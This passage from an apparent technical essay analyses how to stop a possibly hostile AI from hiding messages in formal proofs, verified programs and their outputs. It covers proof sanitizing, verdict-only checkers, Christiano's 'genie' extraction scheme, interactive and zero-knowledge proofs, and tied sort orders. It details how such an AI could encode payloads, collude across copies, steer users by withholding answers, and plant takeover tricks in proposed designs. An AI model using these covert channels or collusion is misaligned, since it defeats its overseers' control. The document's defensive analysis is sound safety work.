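The alternative is to divide each formal proof into small steps and re-prove each step with hints. But more steps mean more room for hidden messages in the hints and more chances for a re-proof to fail. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the AI picks ten lemmas from 200,000 as hints for each, its choices can carry about 154,000 bits in total, or 26,000 if it must pick from a trusted list of 32. If Sledgehammer's 94% rate of one-line proofs applied to the steps, about 60 of the 1,000 would fail, and even one failure leaves the theorem without a complete proof.

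For the longest proofs, the steps that the trusted prover fails to re-prove are a more serious problem than the computing time. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof were one step and took 6.6 seconds, 1,000 processors could attempt them all in about 31 hours. At the same failure rate, about a million steps would still have no replacement.

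## Forcing a unique proof or releasing only the verdict

Strict re-proving prevents the AI from choosing the proof, but it fails whenever the trusted prover can't find one. The user can still learn that the theorem is true by running the kernel on the AI's proof, releasing only the verdict and destroying the file. Christiano also looked for a way to build a complete proof from such verdicts without letting the AI choose the proof.

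### Releasing only the verdict

If the checker can report only "accepted" or "not accepted", the AI can send at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This reduces the specimen's capacity from 8,933 bits to one, and it doesn't require any of the earlier cleaning steps.

"Accepted" means that a valid proof exists, but "not accepted" can mean that the theorem is false, that the AI failed to find a proof, or that it found one and withheld it.

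The limit of one bit holds only if the report contains nothing but the verdict. Lean normally explains why it rejects a file. If the user sees which of five errors caused a rejection, there are six possible reports, counting acceptance, and they can carry 2.6 bits. If the checker reports as soon as it finishes, and the AI can make that happen at any chosen second within ten minutes, the 600 possible times can carry 9.2 bits. The filter in Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* therefore accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten minutes. A very long Lean proof would need a later deadline, but the user would still have to set it in advance.

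Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about whether any filter could withstand a hostile AI. One argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that every program complex enough to check proofs has inputs that break it. Others answered, correctly, that the theorem limits programs that search for proofs, while a checker only has to follow the proof it is given. But one of them also claimed that bug-free checkers already existed, and the Lean kernel bugs of July 2026 show that this was too optimistic. Bugs matter more when the user has destroyed the proof, because nobody can recheck it after the developers fix the kernel. The user should run several independent checkers before destroying the proof, or keep a sealed copy that only checkers may read.

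### A safe oracle of limited use

AI safety researchers call this design the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, after the standard axioms of set theory, which the AI must use to prove its theorems. A fictional conversation between Alice and Bob leads up to the design.

Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that such an AI is only as safe as its goals, so Alice seals it in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link, runs it inside three layers of simulation, tells it nothing about humans, and limits its answers to a few bits sent at fixed times. She wants to ask it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob replies that the AI could pick whichever answer helps a future hostile AI, and that people couldn't check its advice.

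Alice then allows only proofs of theorems that people have chosen beforehand. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 0 or 1, after which Alice destroys the verifier with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work, but he now considers it useless. Alice suggests it could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob answers that researchers in his field, the theory of safe AI, spend most of their time thinking up theorems, not proving them. If researchers had always had the box, he says, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but his field would have gained perhaps a month. Letting the AI suggest theorems would make the box more useful but would also give the AI much more to choose.

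Bob asks whether the oracle could save the world, but most users of a proof assistant want far less. A verdict is enough for people who have already written a program and its specification and only want to know whether the program is correct. This may be the case for the cryptographic code that Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero worked on with AI provers.

### Extracting a proof one bit at a time

A verdict can also answer a narrower question than whether a proof exists, and Christiano uses this to recover a whole proof. He treats the proof as a string of bits and puts each question to a new genie, his name for the hostile AI:

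1. Ask for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter accepts one.
2. Ask for a proof of that length that starts with 0. If the filter accepts one, the first bit is 0. Otherwise it is 1.
3. Find each further bit in the same way, by asking for a proof that starts with the bits found so far followed by 0.

Each genie gives a complete proof to the filter, which checks it and releases only a yes or no. The user ends up with the shortest proof the genies could find, or the alphabetically first one if several tie for shortest.

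Suppose a theorem's shortest valid proofs are four bits long, and there are exactly four of them: 0110, 0111, 1010 and 1101. Eight questions are enough to find the first, 0110.

| Is there a valid proof... | Verdict | Proof so far |
|---|---|---|
| of length 1? | No | |
| of length 2? | No | |
| of length 3? | No | |
| of length 4? | Yes | `????` |
| of length 4 that starts with 0? | Yes | `0???` |
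| of length 4 that starts with 00? | No | `01??` |
| of length 4 that starts with 010? | No | `011?` |
| of length 4 that starts with 0110? | Yes | `0110` |

An AI that submitted one of the four proofs could send two bits through its choice. Under Christiano's procedure, the choice carries no information if every genie submits a suitable proof whenever it can. Asking for the shortest length also removes comments and most detours, because they make a proof longer.

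The filter reports "yes" only when it has a valid proof, so a genie can mislead the user only by withholding one. Christiano therefore frees every genie that gets a "yes" and destroys every genie that gets a "no". In the example, the owner destroys five of the eight genies, although none of the five had a suitable proof to give. One commenter worried that genies with hopeless questions might go on strike. Christiano replied that this wouldn't matter, because nothing they submit can change the verdict.

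The procedure is slow. A proof of n bits takes about 2n questions, half of them for the length and half for the bits. At ten minutes per question, a proof of a trillion bits would take about 38 million years.

### Isolating one proof with random constraints

Christiano also sketched a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a trillion bits, or a little over 13 hours. It finds the length by binary search, first asking for a proof of at most half a trillion bits and then halving the range with each answer. A trillion is about 2^40, so the search takes about 40 questions.

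The user then adds random constraints until only one proof of that length satisfies them all. Each might require some randomly chosen bits to have an even sum. About half of the proofs satisfy each constraint, so if N proofs have the right length, about N/2^k of them satisfy k constraints. Another binary search of about 40 questions finds a k that leaves one or two proofs. Finally, the user asks for the proof itself, and only one message can get through the filter.

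In the four-bit example, N is 4, so two constraints should be enough. If the first and last bits have to differ, only 0111 and 1010 remain. If the two middle bits also have to be equal, only 0111 remains.

The result is a random proof instead of the alphabetically first one. A commenter pointed out that so few yes-or-no answers could not identify the first proof among a huge number, and Christiano agreed. The user's random numbers determine which proof is chosen, so the choice still doesn't depend on what the AI prefers. Christiano credited the trick to "probably Vazirani". Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani had used it to show that finding a solution to a logical formula remains hard even if the formula has only one.

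Sometimes two proofs satisfy the constraints, and the AI could then send one bit by choosing between them. The user can test for this by asking for two different proofs that satisfy the constraints. If the filter accepts the pair, the user draws new constraints.

The faster method makes the AI's task harder. Suppose the cleaned specimen proof has 2^30 versions, all of the shortest length. About 30 constraints then isolate a single version, and the AI has to find that version among about a billion.

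### Whether separate runs would cooperate

Both methods fail if the genies cooperate. In the four-bit example, a single genie can steer the user to 1010 by withholding its proof when the user asks for one that starts with 0. If every genie withholds its proof whenever the user's question doesn't fit a shared plan, they can lead the user to any valid proof they choose. They can then hide as much information as if the AI had submitted that proof directly.

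Most objections to the scheme in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* concern whether genies could agree on such a plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they wouldn't need to communicate, because each genie could work out that the others were in the same situation and predict which plan they would settle on. The commenter jsteinhardt suggested an obvious candidate, the alphabetically first proof that contains a harmful message. Another commenter, cousin_it, feared that an AI with a broad enough view of which worlds might be running it could conspire with AIs elsewhere, or do something strange just before its owner shuts it down.

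Vladimir Nesov thought splitting up the question achieved nothing. He treated the genies as making a single decision because they reason alike. If the threat of destruction is enough to make them honest, the owner could ask for the shortest proof in plain English, and if it isn't, asking bit by bit won't help.

Christiano replied that an owner can punish a lie only by recognizing it, and the owner can't do that with the plain question. In his scheme, a genie's fate depends only on whether it submits a suitable proof, which the filter can check. He was even willing to let the genies talk to each other. His argument relied on each genie caring most about its own release, so that it would gain nothing by sacrificing itself for the others.

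The commenter nshepperd imagined genies with different goals, such as making paperclips and making staples. They might submit only proofs that help free a new AI, which would then partly satisfy each genie's goal. Christiano conceded that this would defeat his scheme if the genies valued the compromise more than their own release. He thought developers could avoid the problem by giving the genies a simple enough goal, such as having someone press a reward button before a punishment button.

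He later noted a gap in the argument. He would have to prove that a rational agent will act in a certain way, and nobody knew how to prove that. For example, an AI that wants its reward button pressed might suspect that it is in a simulation, and that the real button will be pressed only if the simulated AI holds back.

About two years after the post, Wei Dai raised a further problem. The genies might commit to cooperating early on, before any of them knows whether it will have to sacrifice itself. Christiano answered, "This scheme doesn't work." He added that he hadn't defined the problem precisely enough for it to be a real challenge.

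Normalization and strict re-proving remove the AI's choices regardless of its motives. Christiano's extraction depends on those motives, which the user can't check, but the user can reduce that dependence by putting every question to several unrelated provers. No prover can fake a "yes", so one valid proof settles the question, and a wrong "no" stands only if every prover fails to find a proof or withholds it.

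### Verifying that no earlier proof exists

The commenter Oscar_Cunningham proposed asking a single question, which the AI would answer with a proof of the theorem and a proof that no shorter one exists. The filter would check both but release only the proof of the theorem. Christiano doubted that even a very capable AI could show that its proof was the shortest. A computer can in principle try every shorter string, but another commenter put the practical limit at around 2^70 strings, which covers proofs of up to about 70 bits, or nine characters of text.

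The 2022 proposal *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* tries to solve this with interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover exchanges messages with a verifier that makes random choices the prover can't predict. The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that a fast verifier can check any answer a program could compute with a moderate amount of memory, even if the program would take impossibly long to run.

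The alphabetically first of the shortest proofs is such an answer, because a program can find it by trying the candidates in order and reusing the same memory for each. The AI therefore has to convince the verifier that its proof is the first, and only one proof meets that condition. The user can also keep Christiano's questions and require an interactive proof only for the answer "no".

A small example shows how random questions can expose a false claim that no valid string exists. Suppose a checker accepts a two-bit string only if the first bit, x, is 1 and the second bit, y, is 0. The expression x(1 − y) equals 1 for this string and 0 for the other three, so its sum over all four strings is the number of valid ones, which is 1. A dishonest prover claims that the number is 0. The verifier works with remainders after division by 101 and accepts only formulas for straight lines:

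1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true formula is x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. To support its claim, the prover has to send a false formula whose values add up to 0, such as the constant 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7, and asks for the expression as a formula in y. The true formula is 7(1 − y), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. But the prover's previous formula gives 0 at x = 7, so the prover has to send another false formula.
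3. The verifier picks a random number for y and compares the prover's formula with 7(1 − y), which it can calculate itself.

Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each round. Its overall chance is at most about 2%, and replacing 101 with a much larger prime makes that chance negligible.

The verifier does little work, but the prover may have to add up the expression over every possible string, and there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. The 2022 proposal leaves open how much work the prover would need to do. The theorem guarantees only that a moderate amount of memory is enough, and a computation that fits in that memory can still take too long to finish in practice. So an AI might find a proof easily but be unable to show that it is the first.

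Forcing a unique proof takes much less computation if the proof only has to be unique among versions of one argument. If the specimen's last 30 choices between lemmas are independent, the alphabetical rule for ties finds the first of the 2^30 versions after only 30 kernel checks. A different argument would still produce a different proof.

### What the AI can signal by not answering

With interactive proofs, the AI can't pass off a false "no" as true, but it can still decline to prove anything. The 2022 proposal calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. By withholding some answers, an AI could steer its users toward different questions and gradually toward a plan that suits it.

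The proposal includes two remedies for an AI that withholds answers. Users could compare how different AIs do on problems of different difficulty and stop running an AI that they suspect of withholding answers, but this requires knowing in advance how hard a problem is. Users could also decide beforehand which question will follow each possible answer. The AI could then use silence only to select among plans that people had already written, but people might not be able to write a good enough plan.

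When there are many theorems, an AI can send a long message by choosing which ones to prove. Suppose it can prove 372 theorems, as many as there are families of results in OpenAI's October release, and the user publishes a verdict for each. Its choice could carry up to 372 bits. Even if it withheld only ten proofs, the choice of those ten could carry about 63 bits, and a copy of the AI might be able to work out which ones were missing. The user could instead publish one verdict for the whole list, which carries at most one bit, but then a single failure would hide 371 successes.

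Like Christiano, the proposal releases answers only at a fixed deadline, and it treats a late answer as a refusal.

### Subliminal channels

Cryptographers had already found hidden channels in messages that prove who sent them. Such a message includes r extra bits that only the real sender can compute, so a forger guesses them correctly once in 2^r attempts. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons recalls his earlier result that the sender can use some of these bits for a secret message to a chosen receiver. This leaves the visible message unchanged but makes forgery easier. With 20 extra bits, a forger succeeds about once in a million attempts, but if the sender uses eight of them for a secret message, the forger succeeds once in 4,096.

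Zero-knowledge proofs convince people that a statement is true without revealing why. They contain many arbitrary-looking bits, as does the older, usual proof of identity, even though they might seem ideal for releasing only a verdict. Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* gives the example of Alice, who wants to convince Bob that his Sudoku has a solution without spoiling the puzzle. The formal definition uses a simulator, a fast program with which Bob could produce the entire conversation without Alice. Since he could have written her messages himself, he learns nothing from them except that the puzzle has a solution.

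Under a standard assumption, cryptographers can turn an ordinary proof of any statement into a zero-knowledge proof. An AI could therefore show that it has a valid Lean proof without revealing the lemmas or the order of the steps. Everyone could check this for themselves, whereas if they saw only the verdict, they would have to trust whoever ran the kernel.

### How a zero-knowledge proof can carry a payload

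A zero-knowledge proof uses random numbers to hide the argument. In a typical design, the prover first seals its secret values in commitments and later opens only a few. Each commitment mixes a value with a random number, because otherwise a verifier could guess the value, seal the guess in the same way and see whether the two commitments matched.

A dishonest prover can choose these numbers to hide a message, using the same trial and error that works on the hashes of helper lemmas. Setting the first 20 bits of a commitment takes about a million attempts. If the prover encrypts the message first, those 20 bits look as random as any others.

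This doesn't violate the zero-knowledge guarantee, which protects an honest prover's secret from a curious verifier but doesn't limit what a dishonest prover gives away. In *Fair-Zero Knowledge*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat construct an extreme case in which the prover encrypts its secret, attaches it to the proof, and proves in zero knowledge that the attachment is genuine. An accomplice with the decryption key can read the whole secret, and everyone else learns nothing. If the secret were the specimen's original file, the accomplice would receive all 8,933 bits.

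*Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, 1987) had already described undetectable abuses of this kind in a protocol for proving one's identity.

### Fair zero-knowledge

Lepinski and colleagues illustrate the problem with an auctioneer who sells a series of prints from the same etching. The bidders encrypt their bids, and the auctioneer proves in zero knowledge who won each print. A dishonest auctioneer could hide the amount of the winning bid in the proof, giving an accomplice an advantage in the next round.

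Their solution, fair zero-knowledge, moves all the random choices into a setup phase that ends before anyone chooses the theorems. After that, the prover has to follow a fixed procedure, and everyone can check that it does. A promise to take all random numbers from one secret seed would not be enough, because nobody could tell whether the prover had kept that promise.

Much of the proof consists of square roots modulo a product of two primes. Modulo 21, for example, the number 4 has four square roots: 2, 5, 16 and 19. If the prover could send any of them, the choice would carry two bits. The verifier accepts only a root that is less than half of 21 and has Jacobi symbol 1, a label that anyone can compute. Only 5 meets both conditions, so the prover must send it.

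The prover also needs a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can read the prover's secret from the proof. If the prover picked the key alone, it could tell it to an accomplice beforehand. The verifiers therefore generate the key together with the prover, and each sends the prover one message in a physical envelope. After that, the prover may communicate only by public broadcast. As long as one verifier is honest, only the prover learns the key.

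Fair zero-knowledge requires that a statement have only one witness (a secret that makes it true), or at least that the prover find it hard to produce another. Formal proofs rarely meet this condition. Lepinski and colleagues give colouring a graph with three colours as a counterexample. Swapping the colours turns one solution into six, and the choice among them can carry 2.6 bits of a hidden message.

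A theorem has many Lean proofs, and each would lead to a different zero-knowledge proof, so an AI could try different Lean proofs until the zero-knowledge proof began with the bits it wanted. The user could require a Lean proof in the sanitizer's standard form, but the specimen would still have 2^30 proofs in that form.

The prover can also hide messages in the setup phase. Lepinski and colleagues accept this because the prover doesn't yet know the theorems, so it can't reveal anything about how to prove them. But an AI could use the setup to send a message unrelated to the theorems, such as a threat or a plan.

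In *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*, Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues replace the envelopes with one public message from each party before the proof begins. If at least one of the two parties was honest during this setup, the prover can't later send the verifier even one hidden bit without an observer noticing. They also show that no such method can work if both cheat during the setup, except for problems so easy that a fast program can solve them without a prover. Their main example is a computer that malware infects after the setup. A suspect AI is more like a computer that was already infected, and its setup message could contain a payload.

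### Letting a trusted program write the zero-knowledge proof

A user can avoid both weaknesses by having the sanitizer, not the AI, write the zero-knowledge proof. The AI submits an ordinary Lean proof. The sanitizer runs the kernel on it, then uses its own random numbers to prove in zero knowledge that it has a proof the kernel accepts.

The definition of zero knowledge implies that no fast program can determine which valid Lean proof the sanitizer started from, even if that program is a copy of the AI and has all the candidate proofs. The AI's choice among valid proofs therefore has no effect that a receiver could detect. As with a bare verdict, the AI can send at most one bit, by choosing whether to supply a valid proof.

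This guarantee is weaker than a capacity of zero, because a receiver with unlimited computing power might still recover the choice. Ilango explains that classical zero-knowledge proofs, unlike ordinary proofs, need either interaction with the verifier or a trusted setup, and leave a small chance that a false statement passes. He constructs a weaker kind of zero-knowledge proof that avoids all three drawbacks, but its security relies on unproved conjectures.

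The sanitizer also has to hide the length of the AI's Lean proof. If a longer Lean proof led to a longer zero-knowledge proof, the AI could send a message through the length. The user should therefore set a maximum size in advance, and the sanitizer should pad every Lean proof to that size. Processing a short proof then takes as much computation as processing the longest one allowed.

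## What remains in theorem statements, definitions and verified programs

A sanitizer has to keep the theorem statement, because changing it could produce a different theorem. So if the AI wrote the statement, a message hidden in it survives even when a trusted prover replaces the whole proof. The same is true of the definitions the statement uses, and of a program that the AI submits with a proof of its correctness.

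### Choosing which theorem to prove

An AI that can prove any theorem on a list of a million can send log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits by choosing which one to prove. An AI that writes its own statement has more choice. For example, if a theorem holds for every number above 1,000, the AI can state it with any larger threshold and hide a message in the threshold's digits, just as it can in a number named in a proof outline.

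At the end of the conversation between Alice and Bob about a provability oracle, Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems, for example about a tiling agent, an AI that can build successors with the same goals. Bob replies that the AI would then be outlining a framework for future AIs, and could include a trick that lets it take over later. His field had already found several such traps, including Pascal's mugging, in which an agent gives in to a very unlikely threat or promise because the stakes are enormous.

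A valid proof would not protect against a harmful design proposed by an AI, because the kernel checks only that the theorem is true of the design, not that the design is safe to build. The AI wouldn't need a secret code or an accomplice, since people would carry out its plan by building the design.

### Answers that the AI fills in

Users may also want an AI to find something, such as a number or a design, and prove that it has a certain property. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives 20 uses, the first of which is an encryption scheme that resists quantum computers. The user can delete the proof but has to keep the scheme. Such schemes usually contain fixed constants, and the AI could choose constants that encode a message.

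Comparator supports these requests by letting the user leave a definition blank. Lean's documentation gives this example, where `sorry` marks what the AI has to fill in:

```lean
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

Comparator accepts 38, but it would also accept any larger number, so the AI can encode a message of any length in the number it chooses. If the user also requires the number to be the smallest that works, 38 is the only valid answer.

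Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, which documents another proof checker, shows a form that allows only one value:

```lean
theorem question (n : Nat) : P n ↔ n = answer
```

Here `P` is the property the user cares about, and `answer` must be the only number with that property. The AI could still write 3 as `2 + 1` or `1 + 1 + 1`, so the sanitizer should compute the value and print it as a plain number. Some questions have several answers. Both 2 and −2 solve x · x = 4, so if the user accepts either, the AI's choice carries one bit.

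### Equivalent definitions

Definitions that appear only inside the proof are no problem, because normalization unfolds them along with the helper lemmas. Definitions in the theorem statement are harder to remove, because readers need them to understand the result. Here are two ways to define a prime number:

```lean
def isPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  n > 1 ∧ countDivisors n = 2

def noSmallDivisor (n : Nat) : Prop :=
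  n > 1 ∧ ∀ d, 2 ≤ d → d * d ≤ n → n % d ≠ 0
```

The same numbers satisfy `isPrime`, which requires `n` to have exactly two divisors, and `noSmallDivisor`, which requires that no number from 2 up to the square root of `n` divides `n`.

Renaming removes any message in the names `isPrime` and `noSmallDivisor`. Normalization unfolds `n > 1` to `1 < n`, which removes the choice between those spellings too. But normalization can't turn one definition into the other, because `n` is a variable and Lean has no specific number to compute with.

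Much smaller differences also remain. *Lambda Calculus via C# (8) Undecidability of Equivalence* gives the example of a function that adds one to its input. Whoever writes the function can choose `Add x 1` or `Add 1 x`, and renaming does not merge the two. A sanitizer could sort the terms of every sum, but that rule would not merge the two definitions of a prime.

The choice of definition also affects later work. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) uses `isPrime` to specify a program that searches for divisors up to the square root. Their tool split the program's correctness into 15 conditions and proved 14 automatically. The last needed a separate proof that searching up to the square root is enough. `noSmallDivisor` has that limit built in, so it would probably have made this proof much easier. An AI that writes the definitions can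 therefore steer researchers toward some results and away from others, even without a hidden message.

### Why no sanitizer can merge all equivalent definitions

In a newsgroup reply, Michael (1999) gave a short argument against a programming language in which no two different programs are equivalent. In such a language, only one program could run forever without producing a result. Anyone could then tell whether a program ever stops by comparing its text with that one, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program.

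*Rice's Theorem*, a page of university course notes, states more generally that no program can decide which programs have a property that depends only on what they compute, unless all programs have it or none do.

Functions in Lean's logic always give a result, so the argument needs a small change. For any program P, one can define a Lean function that takes a number n and returns 1 if P stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. This function equals the constant function 0 exactly when P never stops. A sanitizer that gave equal functions the same form could therefore decide whether P stops.

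The task is just as hopeless for propositions. Every true proposition is equivalent to `True`, so the sanitizer would have to settle every open problem that an AI could write as a definition. Lean's documentation describes how an AI could exploit this when a user asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and leaves the answer blank. The AI can fill in `RiemannHypothesis` and prove in one step that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore recommends a further check of every filled-in definition, possibly by a person.

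Checking that two definitions are equivalent is much easier if somebody supplies a proof. The user still has to write a trusted definition, but can then ask the AI to prove that its own definition is equivalent. Once the kernel accepts the proof, the user can restate the theorem with the trusted definition and delete the AI's version.

In the Zulip Chat Archive, Lean developer Kim Morrison suggested in December 2025 that people who publish AI-generated proofs put the statement in a separate file, with no custom notation and "ideally few or no definitions". The aim was to stop misleading claims, but the rule also leaves less room for a hidden message.

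### Correct programs with different outputs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) distinguishes a program's specification, code and proof. The specification describes what the program must do, and the proof shows that the code does it. In Lean, the user can delete the proof after checking it and keep the code. In the verification languages Dafny and Verus, code and proof are interleaved, so a tool has to separate them first.

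The code of a verified program can carry a message in its comments, names and structure, as a proof script can. Its output can also carry one, and may reach people who never see the code. Suppose the specification requires a program to sort records by score and keep all of them. Ana has a score of 2, and Ben and Cara each have 1. The specification allows Ben and Cara to appear in either order, so the program can use their order to encode one bit.

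| Input | Output of program A | Output of program B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cara | Ben, Cara, Ana | Cara, Ben, Ana |

Two sorting programs can both meet a specification that doesn't fix the order of tied records, yet put those records in different orders. An AI that chooses between the programs can send one bit to anyone who sees the sorted list. If a list contains 50 pairs of tied records, the order within the pairs can carry 50 bits.

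Ordinary databases already return different correct results for the same query. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022) shows a query that sorts seven rows by their first column, which is 0 in five rows and 1 in the other two. PostgreSQL and MySQL return the five rows with a 0 in different orders. Because some of the rows are identical, the query has only 20 distinguishable correct results, and the choice among them can carry 4.3 bits.

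A program can also make its output depend on data that the AI never saw. For example, program B could put Cara before Ben only if Cara's salary is higher. A company that published the sorted names would reveal something about the salaries, even though the program provably sorts correctly. Each run on new data could leak more. The specification could forbid the output from depending on the salaries, but the AI could still choose a fixed order for ties.

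### Tightening the specification

A sort is stable if tied records keep their original order. In the example, Ben comes before Cara in the input, so only program A's output is allowed. In *A bargain for mergesorts*, Cohen and Sakaguchi (2024) prove that any two stable sorts give the same output for every list if the comparison can rank any two items and is consistent. Requiring stability therefore leaves the output no capacity to carry a hidden message.

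The stricter specification takes more work to prove. Cohen and Sakaguchi note that most published verifications of sorting programs do not cover stability. Their method reduces the work for mergesort, which splits a list into pieces and merges them in order. They replace every merge with joining the pieces end to end, and prove that the result is the original list. If it isn't, the program has moved pieces around and isn't stable.

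Programs with identical outputs can still behave differently. Cohen and Sakaguchi describe one kind of mergesort that crashes on long lists in most programming languages and another that does not. A receiver who can watch the program run could tell them apart, so the user may also have to control running time and memory.

For other programs, the user can check whether the specification allows more than one output for the same input. Feng and colleagues test this by searching at random for a second acceptable output. In one example, a program has to report whether a list is a rotation of a sorted list. The draft specification required only that the list have this property if the program answers "true". For the list 1, 2, 3, the test showed that "false" was also acceptable, so a program that always answers "false" would have passed. Requiring "true" exactly when the list has the property fixes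 the mistake.

Random tests can miss a second valid output, so a user who needs certainty should have a prover show that none exists. Some tasks have many equally good answers, such as several shortest routes between two places. The specification then needs a rule for ties, such as choosing the alphabetically first route, and the program may need more computation to find that answer.

The AI should not write the specification without review, because a looser specification gives the AI more choice. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a verifier accepts even a specification that requires nothing. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), an AI had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor. It required only that they not both be even, which also allows 3 and 6. One AI-written specification in *VerusEval* (2026) fixed the length of a list but did not require it to be one of the permitted lists.

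Carefully prepared specifications can have the same problem. Feng and colleagues found that about 10% of the reference specifications in two benchmarks were too weak or did not express the intended property correctly.

### Replacing the program or its output

A trusted tool can also write a new program from the specification without seeing the suspect AI's version. The suspect AI then cannot influence the order of ties, even if the specification doesn't determine it. This is strict re-proving applied to programs, and the tool has to be independent of the suspect AI for the same reasons.

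Bursuc and colleagues measured how often ordinary language models could write a program and its proof from a formal specification. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, usually with five attempts per task. The tasks differed between languages, and most asked for a single function. Models have improved since 2025, but larger programs would be harder.

A new program may also be slower than the AI's. Sometimes the user can run the specification itself. For example, `countDivisors` is an ordinary Lean function that can be used to test for primes. For a number near a trillion, it would try about a trillion possible divisors, while the program that stops at the square root would try about a million.

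If only the output can carry a message, a small trusted program can clean the output instead. For example, it can reorder tied items in a sorted list by a fixed rule.

LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization* describes an option in a widely used C++ library that shuffles a list before sorting it, to find software that wrongly relies on the order of ties. Google found a couple of thousand tests that did. A hostile program could still order ties by salary after the input was shuffled. Shuffling the ties in the output would prevent this, but results would then differ from run to run.

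Google's experience also shows that replacing a program people already use can cause problems. According to Hyrum's law, a rule of thumb among programmers, once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its visible behaviors. Changing how a program orders ties can therefore break other software, even though nobody promised the old order.

### Fixing the question before the AI answers

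People should write the theorem statement, its definitions and any program specification before the AI starts work. Otherwise, the AI's choices in these parts can also carry hidden bits, and people have to add those bits to the capacity of the proof.

Suppose the AI chose the specimen's theorem from a million candidates and wrote five definitions for it, each in one of eight equivalent forms. The choice of theorem can hide about 20 more bits, and the choice of forms can hide another 15.

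| Treatment of the specimen's proof | People wrote the statement | AI chose the theorem and definitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,933 bits | 8,968 bits |
| All steps up to normalization | 30 bits | 65 bits |
| Strict re-proving | 0 bits | 35 bits |

The 35 bits are negligible compared with the capacity of an untouched proof, but they are all that remains after strict re-proving. If the trusted prover receives the AI's intermediate claims as hints, the bits in those claims add to the total.

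The order of work also matters. A user could copy the statement from the AI's finished file and then run comparator on it. Comparator would still test whether the proof is valid, but the copied statement would contain all of the AI's choices.

Writing everything in advance takes skilled work. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) describes formal specifications as slow to write, error-prone and scarce in real software. Researchers often don't know the right statement until they have seen part of the answer, as Bob complained about his own field. They can let the AI suggest a statement and then write their own version, but they should still count the bits in whatever they keep from the suggestion.

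## What readers and libraries lose, and what can be restored

Removing the AI's choices also removes things that honest users want. How much they lose depends on how they use the proof. Some only want to know that the theorem is true. Others want to cite the theorem in later proofs, keep its proof working as the library changes, or learn from the ideas in the proof.

| Step | Knowing it is true | Citing it | Maintaining the proof | Learning from it |
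|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete comments | No harm | No harm | Some harm | Serious harm |
| Standard layout | No harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Standard names | No harm | Helper lemmas change names | Some harm | Serious harm |
| Release only the proof term | No harm | No harm | Serious harm | Serious harm |
| Normalize the term | No harm | Helper lemmas disappear | Serious harm | Serious harm |
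| Shorten the proof | No harm | No harm | Mixed | Often helps |
| Prove the theorem again | No harm | No harm | Often helps | Loses the AI's idea |
| Release only the verdict | Users must trust whoever ran the checker | Needs a new axiom | Leaves nothing to maintain | Loses everything |

The second column is mostly harmless because the sanitizer checks every proof it releases with the kernel, and anyone else can run the same check.

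### Citing a theorem without seeing its proof

A later proof that cites a theorem needs only the theorem's statement and the kernel's acceptance of it. Lean's module system is built around this separation of statement from proof. It divides each file into a public part, which importing files can see, and a private part. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Source Files and Modules*, the proof of a theorem goes in the private part even if the theorem is public.

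Mathlib switched to the new module system in November 2025. Morrison (2025), in *Mathlib has moved to the new module system*, described changing a proof in the middle of the library and rebuilding instantly, because proof irrelevance means that files citing the theorem don't need rechecking. In the same discussion, Sebastian Ullrich reported that the memory needed to build or open Mathlib had fallen by 48%. A sanitizer that replaces a theorem's proof makes the same kind of change as Morrison's edit, so it doesn't disturb later work that cites the theorem.

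As an exception, a file can use `import all` to see another file's private part, though by default only within the same package. Files that have not adopted the module system also ignore its visibility rules, according to the Lean Language Reference's *The Module System*. In such a file, a definition can take its value from a proof. The manual's example leaves a number blank, and Lean infers that it is 2 from a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. A sanitizer that edits scripts should fill in such blanks before it replaces the proof.

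People may also want to cite the helper lemmas, which normalization removes. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) gives an idea of how much they would lose. It compares Mathlib and two other libraries that people review line by line with four that AI systems wrote with little such review. The AI systems had marked 14–37% of their named items, such as theorems and definitions, as private, which means no other file can cite them. In the human-written libraries, the figure was 1–4%. In two of the AI-generated libraries, at least half of the text was in items that the library used exactly once, against 31% in Mathlib.

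The helper lemmas in an AI's proof are often less useful to others than those in Mathlib, but most of them are still public. A user who wants to keep one can write its statement themselves and treat it as a separate theorem, because copying the AI's statement would also copy the choices in its wording.

A sanitizer that keeps helper lemmas can make them awkward to cite if it uses the same kind of bracket for every argument, because users may then have to supply each argument by hand. Mathlib's convention is to make an argument implicit when Lean can infer it from the others. The sanitizer can apply this rule because the rule depends only on the lemma's statement. The result might even improve on the original, since 44–54% of the theorems in the AI-generated libraries have three or more explicit arguments, compared with 23–31% in the human-written ones.

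If the user releases only a verdict, later files have no proof to import. They can declare the theorem as an axiom instead, but Lean will then list that axiom for every result that depends on it. Comparator will reject those results unless the user adds the axiom to the permitted list.

### Keeping a proof working

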